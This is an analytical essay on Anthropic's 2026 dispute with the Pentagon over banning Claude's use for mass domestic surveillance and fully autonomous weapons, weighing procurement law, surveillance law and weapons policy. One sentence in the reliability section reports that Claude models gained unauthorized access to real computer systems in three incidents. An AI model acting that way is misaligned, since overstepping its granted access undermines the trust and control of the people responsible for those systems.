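Procurement lawyers do not regard use restrictions as unusual. "Contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time," Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). How far they can restrict it depends on how the government buys. When an agency buys a commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the starting point, and the agency may have to pay for broader rights. When it adds an AI feature to an existing software license, the terms of the main agreement usually prevail. The law firm Thompson Hine likewise says the government has traditionally bought software under standard commercial licenses, modified to fit federal law.

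Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was instead an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement for research and prototypes that is exempt from the main federal purchasing rules. The parties negotiate the terms, and no default favors either side. So the Pentagon could insist on all lawful uses and Anthropic could refuse.

Tillipman does not count how many defense contracts contain use limits, or name another supplier that has barred a whole category of military operation. Many ordinary license terms, such as caps on users or bans on copying, protect a vendor's revenue or intellectual property. Anthropic's restrictions limited what the military could do with the product, which a general may reasonably find harder to accept.

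Michael prefers to compare Claude to an aircraft. He recalls telling Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to," because whoever buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed decides where it flies. But manufacturers build military planes to the government's requirements, while Claude began as a commercial product that the Pentagon uses under license.

He also called Claude "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a better argument than the plane example. A broad ban is riskier for the buyer of a general-purpose model than for the buyer of an aircraft, because it applies wherever the department uses the model, including in jobs that nobody had thought of when the two sides signed.

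Anthropic also has more reason than Boeing to want use restrictions, because Boeing can test a plane for the missions it will fly, while Anthropic cannot test Claude for every use that three million people might find for it. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". She hoped Anthropic was asking what the military was trying to do so that it could help safely, and she did not see why the question should upset anyone.

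## Anthropic's case for keeping two restrictions

Amodei answered the comparison with Boeing in an interview on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against the company (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He said that generals understand aircraft because aircraft have been around for a long time, while AI is new and changes much faster.

Besides its argument about what a manufacturer knows, Anthropic argues that surveillance law has gaps, that some uses of AI are wrong, and that a company may decline a sale. It often makes these arguments without separating them, although they support different conclusions. The right to decline a sale, for example, would protect a restriction whether or not it was wise.

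Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's main public text on the restrictions. His main objection to mass domestic surveillance was that it was "incompatible with democratic values", while he excluded fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models could not run them reliably. He added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither restriction had slowed the military's use of Claude.

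### Claude's reliability

The technical argument is mostly about weapons. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. In the interview, he said that a model might target the wrong person, shoot a civilian or fire on its own side, and might lack the judgment a human soldier would show. He also said that AI models have a basic unpredictability that their makers have not solved.

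Later events gave some support to the claim that even Anthropic cannot fully predict what Claude will do when it acts on its own. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, though these were security failures rather than battlefield ones.

It is less clear that Anthropic is the best judge of when a model is ready. In its April brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic wrote that the government puts every model through "rigorous and multilayered testing" before deploying it and can test any aspect of its behavior. Anthropic was arguing that it could not sabotage Claude, but if the government can test Claude that thoroughly, it does not have to take Anthropic's word on reliability either. Anthropic presumably knows more about how Claude tends to fail, but the Pentagon knows more about the mission,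 which affects how much error is acceptable. The same error rate might be tolerable in a system that shoots down drones over open sea and appalling in one that fires into a city.

Amodei treats the weapons ban as temporary. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he told the interviewer that Anthropic was not "categorically against" them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable and to prototype them in a closed test environment. By his account, the department was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

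But Amodei's statement doesn't specify what error rate or test would end the ban, or who would decide. A Pentagon planner could reasonably worry that a temporary ban would become permanent. Amodei admits in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, that Anthropic has repeatedly found its own voluntary safety rules too rigid, because lines that seemed important in advance looked silly later.

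### Who controls an army of drones

Amodei has another worry about weapons that better models would not resolve. His "main fear" in the essay is that one person or a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Governments that want to repress their people have so far needed humans to carry out the orders, and humans sometimes refuse. In the interview, he imagined one person or a small group controlling ten million drones and asked who would be able to say no.

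This worry grows as the technology improves, because more reliable drones are a better tool for seizing power. Amodei could therefore still object to a model that passed every reliability test. He wrote in February that autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and in the essay he suggested that oversight might have to involve branches of government other than the executive. He did not say what arrangement would be enough.

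Anthropic's lawyers used only part of this reasoning. In the April brief, they explained the weapons restriction by citing the danger that an error by Claude might kill service members or civilians. That argument is probably easier to make in court, because judges don't have to imagine an American government turning drones on its own citizens. It also makes the restriction look more temporary than the essay does.

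### Surveillance and the gap in the law

Amodei's legal argument concerns surveillance. He wrote in February that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable model could combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and do this for millions of people.

His essay gives a more extreme example. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could transcribe it, interpret it and estimate how loyal most citizens are. On this view, Americans' privacy has depended partly on how much work surveillance used to take, and AI removes that protection without any change in the law.

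Amodei's objection goes beyond the gap in the law. He told the interviewer that a government watching its own people in this way misuses its power "even where it's technically legal". He says he would support legislation to close the gap, or even a constitutional amendment. An all-lawful-uses clause would then exclude the practice too, and Anthropic's ban would add nothing. But Congress might instead decide to allow the practice. Anthropic would then have to give way if the gap were its only objection, but Amodei evidently would not.

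The interviewer also asked what would happen if AI kept advancing too quickly for Congress to catch up. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once". This isn't very convincing, since he had just said that the computation going into AI models doubles every four months, and new capabilities could open new gaps. His better point was that the problems are few, since Anthropic had found only two uses it wanted to keep out of the contract.

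### Principle and the company's mission

The strongest basis for the surveillance restriction is moral. In the essay, Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defense except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He calls domestic mass surveillance a "bright red line" and "entirely illegitimate". He finds it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons because democracies could have legitimate uses for them, such as defending Taiwan.

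The weapons restriction could end once the models are reliable and someone other than a few commanders can stop the weapons, but the surveillance restriction has no such end point.

In the brief, Anthropic argues that removing the two restrictions would conflict with its founding mission of making AI serve humanity's long-term benefit. The company has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. But a general commitment to safe AI does not determine which military uses a company should refuse, and Anthropic had already found that it could drop most of its other limits for the military.

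On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tries to limit catastrophic risks from its models. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the new version as weaker and notes that Anthropic had originally pledged to stop training new models unless it could guarantee safety measures in advance. The change is a fair reason to doubt that any of the company's principles are permanent. Still, keeping the two restrictions that week is better evidence of sincerity than a mission statement, because dropping them would have spared Anthropic a serious penalty.

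### The right to decline a sale

Amodei told the interviewer that "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want" and that the government could use another contractor if it disliked Anthropic's terms. In court, the company applied the same principle to the Pentagon. It wrote that the First Amendment does not entitle a contractor to a government contract or to its preferred terms, and that if the two sides could not agree, "they should not work together".

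People can accept this argument without agreeing with Amodei about drones or data. It applies equally to both restrictions, even if the models or the law change. But it shows only that Anthropic was allowed to refuse, and a competitor could use the same freedom to sell the Pentagon a model with no limits.

In practice, the Pentagon was also less free to switch suppliers than Amodei implied. In the same interview, he said military officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six months, 12 months or perhaps longer. Anthropic's offer of a gradual transition would have eased this problem.

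### Targeting, cyber operations and other uses Anthropic accepted

Amodei said that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 percent of what the Pentagon wanted to do, but he did not explain how he got that figure. His February statement lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude. A week later Anthropic wrote that it was "very proud" of this work, and that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

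The essay's rule explains most of these choices. Breaking into a foreign military's computers does not make the United States more like an autocracy, at least not in the way that watching its own citizens would. If Claude helps find a target and an officer decides whether to strike, a person can still refuse.

However, the rule does not quite match the restrictions Anthropic sought in the negotiations. Amodei's other "bright red line" in the essay is mass propaganda, but Anthropic did not make that a third condition, and his February statement doesn't mention it. The essay also puts AI for strategic decision-making in the same difficult category as autonomous weapons, but the company sought no separate limit on it. Perhaps Anthropic thought these uses were less likely, or didn't expect to win more than two conditions.

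Reliability doesn't separate the accepted uses from the refused ones very well either. If Claude misreads an intelligence report and a hurried officer approves the strike, the error can still kill civilians even though a human made the decision. Opinio Juris similarly argues that AI decision-support systems, which advise people on military decisions, have had less scrutiny than autonomous weapons and need more. I think this is the strongest objection to the choice of restrictions, because Claude was already supporting military planning, while Amodei had seen no evidence that anyone in the military had tried either of the uses he banned.

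Some of Anthropic's supporters would go further than the company. A group of Catholic moral theologians filed the *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026) in its support and cited the Holy See's renewed call for a moratorium on developing AI weapons, whereas Anthropic had offered to help develop them. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) argued that keeping a human in the kill chain only partly addressed the concern about democracy.

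The surveillance restriction also protects only Americans. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and in the essay he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. But he also writes that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. If so, it is hard to see why a victim's nationality should matter. Anthropic's restriction does not address the profiling of millions of ordinary foreigners, which is different from spying on a hostile government.

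### A private company's judgment

The interviewer asked Amodei why Americans should trust the head of a private company with these decisions instead of their government. Thayer and Pentagon officials raised much the same objection. Amodei conceded much of it, saying that the arrangement was "not tenable in the long term" and that Congress should set the limits. In the essay, he calls AI companies themselves a danger and doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough to control them.

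He defends the restrictions as a stopgap. Congress is slow, and he thinks that until it acts, the people who see the technology up close should refuse the few uses that worry them most. Refusing also gives a company less power than supplying a surveillance system and directing how the government uses it. But Congress may never act, and a temporary private rule could then last for years without anyone having voted for it.

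### Changes since February

Anthropic has changed its tone more than its position. Mike Masnick, who already thought the company's limits "modest", called its statement of 5 March "groveling" in Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). He pointed to Amodei's use of the name Department of War, his pride in the military work, and his apology for a leaked internal message. But the statement kept both exceptions, and the company defended them again in its April brief.

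Anthropic has changed its general usage rules slightly. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to company terms, records a revision that took effect on 12 November 2026. The revision added provisions on weapons development and clarified that the policy does not exclude any whole industry, as long as each use complies. Anthropic can write different terms for government customers, so the revision is weak evidence of what it would now accept from the Pentagon.

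In October the company also had to describe the dispute to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its share-offering documents listed the Pentagon among the risks to the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company warned in the same filing of "political backlash" over its stance on AI safety. Companies disclose almost every risk they can think of in such filings, so these disclosures are only weak evidence that Anthropic expects to keep the two restrictions.

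## Whether existing law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans

In public statements on 26 February, Parnell and Amodei disagreed about whether mass surveillance of Americans was legal. Parnell wrote that it was illegal, which implied that Anthropic's ban was unnecessary. Amodei wrote that some of it was legal because the law had not caught up with AI.

The government generally needs a judge's approval to make a company hand over records of people's movements or their private messages. Agencies say they need no approval to buy similar records from a data broker, and no court has squarely decided whether they are correct. The law also barely regulates what an analyst, or a model, may work out from records the government already has. Parnell's claim is therefore fairly accurate for data the government demands. Amodei's is more accurate for data it buys, although he treated an open constitutional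 question as settled.

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both civil liberties groups, make the fullest case for Amodei's reading in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal on 16 March. Both have long experience of surveillance cases, usually opposing the government, so their brief is well informed but not neutral.

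### The Fourth Amendment and phone location records

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". A court first asks whether the government carried out a search, which usually means intruding on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If so, the court asks whether the search was reasonable. For police looking for evidence of a crime, that normally requires a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. If there was no search, the police did not need a warrant.

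In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have voluntarily given that information to a business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would leave most of what people do on a smartphone unprotected, since some company nearly always has a record of it.

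The Court refused to go that far in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, holding that police conducted a search when they ordered a phone company to turn over seven days of records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. It reasoned that following someone for a long time used to be difficult and costly, so police rarely did it, but phone records let them reconstruct anyone's past movements with a few clicks. The Court thus accepted part of the argument Amodei made in his essay eight years later, that privacy has depended on how much work surveillance takes.

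On 29 June 2026, the day before the Pentagon emails appeared in the court file, the US Supreme Court extended the rule in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the bank. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters and updated every two minutes. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining these records was a search, even though the police took only two hours of data and a company held it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that officials could otherwise use such records to see who had attended a gun show or a political rally. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

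After this ruling, the government would find it very hard to argue that police don't need a warrant to demand that Google give them a list of everyone at a political rally. Intelligence agencies might still claim that different rules apply to them, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were both criminal cases.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A federal court authorizes the program once a year, and US communications companies must cooperate. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, does much of the collecting. The program has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, according to official reports cited by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

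If an American emails one of those targets, the agencies may collect the message. They can keep it for years, and analysts can search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. Officials call the collection of Americans' messages "incidental". The two groups object to the word because everyone involved expects the collection to happen, and they argue that it was one of the purposes of the law.

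Congress could not agree on the program's future in the spring. The law was due to expire on 20 April. After attempts to renew it for five years and for 18 months failed, Congress extended it to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal that would have required the FBI to provide written statements for searches involving Americans' information, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate did not take it up, and both chambers settled for a 45-day extension, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Another temporary extension failed in June. On 12 June the law was about to lapse, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

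McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the collection can continue after a lapse until the court's current yearly authorization runs out, and that companies must keep handing over material until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating while they challenged the program in court, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Even if the program ended altogether, the agencies would not automatically lose the messages they had already stored.

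An all-lawful-uses contract would let analysts use Claude to search those messages. Anthropic's ban might have allowed this too. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology cite a New York Times report suggesting that the company had not objected to its tools being used on information collected under the Act. They say this raises questions about which uses Anthropic meant to rule out.

### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own rules

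The NSA also collects communications abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981. No court approves this collection in advance. Americans' data often passes through other countries or sits on servers there, so the agency collects a good deal of it. News reports in 2013 and 2014 described the NSA collecting nearly five billion phone-location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day worldwide. The current figures are secret.

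The Pentagon's 2016 manual on handling information about Americans lets its intelligence staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information if they reasonably believe they need it for one of the department's functions. According to the ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology, the department counts information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase" as publicly available. Under that definition, commercially sold phone location data could qualify.

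The two groups doubt that even this mild test covers the largest purchases. An agency that buys a worldwide dataset can say it was looking for foreigners and did not "intentionally" collect the data on Americans in it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, told them in a 2024 policy to limit their collection of sensitive personal information as far as feasible, but only where doing so is consistent with their mission or administrative needs.

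These rules limit what staff can do day to day. But the executive branch wrote them and can loosen them without a vote in Congress, so they only weakly support the claim that mass surveillance is illegal.

### Buying data from brokers

Many phone apps record where their users go. Brokers gather this information, combine it with other records and sell it, and they have sold it to the Pentagon. In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which staff could search with approval from the agency's own officials. In December 2023, an under secretary of defense confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the department's intelligence components bought such data.

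The brief gives several other examples. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Military customers also bought data from a company whose sources included a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The NSA, US Cyber Command and other parts of the Pentagon bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

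No statute clearly forbids the government from buying Americans' data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data, but it covers demands on companies that provide communication or remote computing services, not data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not explicitly mention purchases, and the Pentagon says the law does not cover them.

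The Fourth Amendment is therefore the main possible limit. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address buying data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has described other possible arguments for allowing such purchases, including that the company selling the data can consent to the sale and that intelligence work is a "special need" with its own rules.

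*Chatrie* weakens these arguments but does not settle the matter. Kagan's opinion describes the search in one place as police "demand" for location records and in another as the moment they "acquire" them. A purchase fits only the second description. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the Court was moving toward protecting any sensitive information about a person that another party collects and owns. If he is right, that protection could eventually cover data held by brokers.

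Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it should make no difference whether the government paid for the data, because someone whose flashlight app sells their location has even less idea that they are sharing it than a Google user does. Jake Laperruque also worked on the civil liberties groups' brief, so their view is not independent of it. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* is more cautious and says the ruling does not address whether the government can buy data as any private customer can. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) reports that the courts have not directly decided the question.

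Amodei's February claim that the government can buy such records without a warrant accurately described what agencies were doing and what courts had so far allowed. It was less certain that the Constitution permits these purchases, and that became more doubtful in June. But a ruling against them could take years. Agencies keep the purchases secret, which makes them hard to challenge, and the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the police obtained their warrant.

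### An example: phones near a church

Suppose a Pentagon counterintelligence office suspects that an unidentified foreign agent is recruiting soldiers at a large church near an army base. It buys six months of location data from 8,000 phones on the surrounding streets. It then asks Claude to identify the owners, add what it can find about their browsing and social lives, and rank them by how suspicious they look. The case is imaginary, but government agencies have bought each kind of data or tool it involves.

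| Step | If the office demands the data from a company | If the office buys the data or already has it |
|---|---|---|
| Get location records for phones near the church | Generally a warrant | No warrant, in the Pentagon's view; the courts have not decided |
| Find out who owns each phone | Some legal process; in *Chatrie*, the same warrant covered it | No warrant to infer names from other data |
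| Add web-browsing records | A warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the record | No warrant, in the Pentagon's view |
| Add public social media posts | Not needed, since anyone can read them | No warrant |
| Add private messages | Generally a warrant or an order from the surveillance court | Often no warrant if an agency collected them under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333, though internal rules apply |
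| Build profiles and rank 8,000 people | Does not arise | No warrant requirement aimed at the analysis itself |

The police in *Chatrie* did something similar on a small scale. Google first gave them data on 19 phones, without names, then more data on nine of those, and finally three names. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurrence that the police had asked for further data on all 19 and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. An office that has bought the data doesn't have to go back to a company for the next step. Claude could often work out a person's name from where the phone is at night and where it goes on weekdays.

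Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the office could use Claude for everything in the right-hand column until a court or Congress intervened. Its lawyers would not have to stretch the law much, because they would be applying the department's existing position.

Anthropic's ban would probably have stopped the last step, since nearly all of the 8,000 people are under no individual suspicion. But Amodei wrote that the company supports AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and the office could say it was looking for one foreign agent. The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not make clear whether the ban would cover such a search. Even if it did, the ban would only keep Claude out of the work, not make the work illegal, so the office could still buy the data and analyze it with other software.

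The Pentagon's reported position on 27 February was a limit on surveillance that still allowed Claude to analyze bulk data. Under that limit, the office could have carried out the whole exercise.

### Government lawyers and the meaning of "lawful"

The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology also argue that "lawful" is a poor safeguard even where a statute seems strict, because government lawyers have sometimes stretched the wording in secret. Their clearest example is Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials decided that this covered records of almost every phone call in the United States, reasoning that a few might prove useful later. The program ran for nearly a decade. The public learned of it from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

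An official could have said in 2012, as Parnell did this year, that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. The government's lawyers would have agreed while the phone program was running, because they did not think it broke the law. This is a good reason not to treat Parnell's statement as a safeguard, even if he was sincere.

But the same episode shows that courts and Congress can act once people know what is happening. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program, and Congress voted to end it. People seldom find out, though, that an agency has watched them. The two groups describe how the government gets lawsuits dismissed by arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show they were affected, or that the case would expose state secrets.

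The groups have less evidence about AI. They argue that a model can get through datasets in moments, while dozens of analysts would need weeks or months. That is plausible given what current models can do. But the brief does not identify a case in which the Pentagon ran a language model over Americans' purchased data, and the groups acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about how the government uses these tools. Warren asked Hegseth in March whether his department used AI to analyze bulk data on US nationals, or planned to.

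### The military's limited role at home

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that all this has little to do with the military. Since 1878, the Posse Comitatus Act has generally barred the armed forces from enforcing civilian law. Many of the brief's most worrying examples of AI use come from other departments. Customs and Border Protection uses software to pick out drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns, and the State Department uses AI to review social media for signs of terrorist sympathies. The Pentagon's intelligence work is mostly about foreign threats.

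Congressional committees and inspectors general can also investigate the Pentagon, and a court reviews the Section 702 program every year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published long reports on both the phone-records program and Section 702 in 2014. Congressional oversight has had some effect, since much of what the public knows about data purchases comes from the Pentagon's answers to Wyden.

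This reply gives reason to think the Pentagon is less likely to run a large program against Americans, or to keep one hidden forever, but it doesn't show that such a program would be illegal. The 1878 law limits the military's part in law enforcement, and an intelligence office can buy and study data without arresting anyone. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are both part of the Pentagon, have bought Americans' data. Oversight can also be slow. The board's report on phone records came out after Snowden's leak, when the program had been running for years.

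### "Mass surveillance" as a contract term

"Mass surveillance" has no settled definition in US law. The Fourth Amendment deals with searches, while the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates "electronic surveillance", a technical term that does not cover every way of gathering information about people. The Pentagon's manual has rules on collecting information about "U.S. persons". An official could therefore honestly say that the department does no mass surveillance while its analysts study purchased records on a million Americans.

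The phrase leaves at least three questions open: how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass", whether buying or analyzing data is surveillance, and whom the ban protects. Anthropic's varied wording makes the third question harder to answer. A ban on surveillance "of Americans" might not cover a foreign student living in Ohio, while a ban on "domestic" surveillance would cover the student but perhaps not an American living in Berlin. The civil liberties groups avoid this problem in their brief by defining "Americans" to include both people in the United States and US persons abroad.

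An undefined term in a contract favors whoever applies it first. Here that would have been the Pentagon, because Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude. To enforce the ban, the company would first have had to learn about a forbidden use, perhaps from a leak, and then show that its own reading of "mass surveillance" was correct. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon raise a similar problem.

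The vagueness could also have hurt the Pentagon. A cautious analyst with a good reason to examine 50 phones might have avoided using Claude because nobody could say whether 50 was too many.

A clearer clause would have named the acts it banned. It could, for example, have barred using Claude to identify or profile people in the United States from bulk data, including purchased data, without a court order or specific grounds to suspect each person. Lawyers would still have argued over "bulk" and "specific grounds", but not over whether the ban covered purchased data. The limit on bulk data that the Pentagon wanted to delete came closest to this.

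## Whether existing rules already keep people in control of weapons

In February, Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). He called mass surveillance illegal but did not say the law forbade such weapons. No treaty bans them, and the main American rules are in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite.

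The Pentagon could mean what Parnell wrote and still refuse Anthropic's ban, because "human involvement" need not include a decision on each strike. Suppose an officer launches a drone and tells it to destroy any enemy tanks it finds in a certain valley over the next hour. The officer is involved, so the drone seems to pass Parnell's test. But nobody chooses the individual tanks, so Anthropic would probably have called the drone fully autonomous. The department also objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. Unlike the department's own policy, a limit in the contract could not have been changed without Anthropic's agreement.

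The meaning of "human involvement" matters more as the Pentagon spends more on autonomy. In late 2025 it set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a budget of $225 million. The request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next steps toward a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

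### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a March primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version was therefore in force throughout the negotiations with Anthropic.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines.

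Its central rule is that designers must let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where and when to use a weapon and what it may attack, so a person does not have to approve every attack. The weapon must then finish within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

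Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, objected that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. The wording is flexible because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a crowded town need different amounts of human control. But the Pentagon could therefore approve a weapon that chooses its own targets and still say it had followed the rule. When the department released the 2023 version, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

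The directive's stricter requirement is that most autonomous weapons pass a senior review twice, first before formal development and again before the military fields them. Three officials must approve development: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place.

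The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has had a legal review. This senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised defenses against incoming attacks, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four reviewing officials, including Michael, can request a waiver. After a waiver, the general rule on human judgment, the testing requirements and the duty to obey the law of war still apply, but senior officials no longer confirm that the weapon meets them.

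Everyone who votes in this process works for the president, and the directive gives Congress and the courts no part in approving a weapon. Reviewers also examine one system at a time, so every drone in an army could pass review. The directive therefore does little to address Amodei's fear of a few people controlling such an army.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires him to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether he has issued the update.

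The president's order calls for AI systems that are reliable, controllable and respect the chain of command. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator who watches a group of drones and can call them off might satisfy that definition without approving any strike. The order does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it also does not tell Hegseth to delete the rule on it.

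Michael Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, saw "a lot more continuity here than change", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who founded the department's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not a sweeping overhaul. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a fast rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

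Even if the new text turns out to be strict, Anthropic could not have relied on it under an all-lawful-uses clause. The directive is an internal policy, so a use that breaks it may still be legal, and a later secretary could loosen it. Hegseth's January memorandum also called for a board that could waive requirements not set by statute, which might include parts of the directive. A Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but that approval does not make them law.

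### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, applies whatever weapon a military uses. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is.

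Under the directive, the people who authorize, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must follow the law of war and use "appropriate care". A commander who releases a drone without good reason to expect that it can tell a tank from a school bus may break the law, even though the drone selects the target.

None of these rules expressly requires a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with them, and if that means judgment about each attack, the law already requires much of what Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon's directive rests on the assumption that commanders can exercise that judgment earlier, when they plan an operation and set the weapon's limits. Governments have not settled this disagreement, or even agreed in international talks on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

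Recent negotiations suggest that the US government does not want much more detail in international rules. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that American and Russian diplomats at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 cut wording that would have required militaries to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. If the report is accurate, the United States opposed an international version of a standard that Trump had set for his own agencies in June. Governments often accept a standard at home but don't want other countries to enforce it on them, so this is only weak evidence that the Pentagon plans to use unreliable weapons.

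### Three examples

The table shows how the law, the 2023 directive and Anthropic's restriction apply to three hypothetical systems. The law and the directive cover any such system, but Anthropic's restriction covers only those that run on Claude.

| System | Law of armed conflict | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model drafts a target list and an officer approves each target | Allowed, if the officer takes feasible precautions | Semi-autonomous at most; no senior review | Allowed |
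| A missile defense system fires without waiting for approval, but an operator can stop it | Allowed, with the same duties | Autonomous; often exempt from senior review | Apparently allowed |
| A drone searches an area and picks its own targets | Allowed where commanders can meet their duties | Autonomous; two senior reviews unless waived | Barred |

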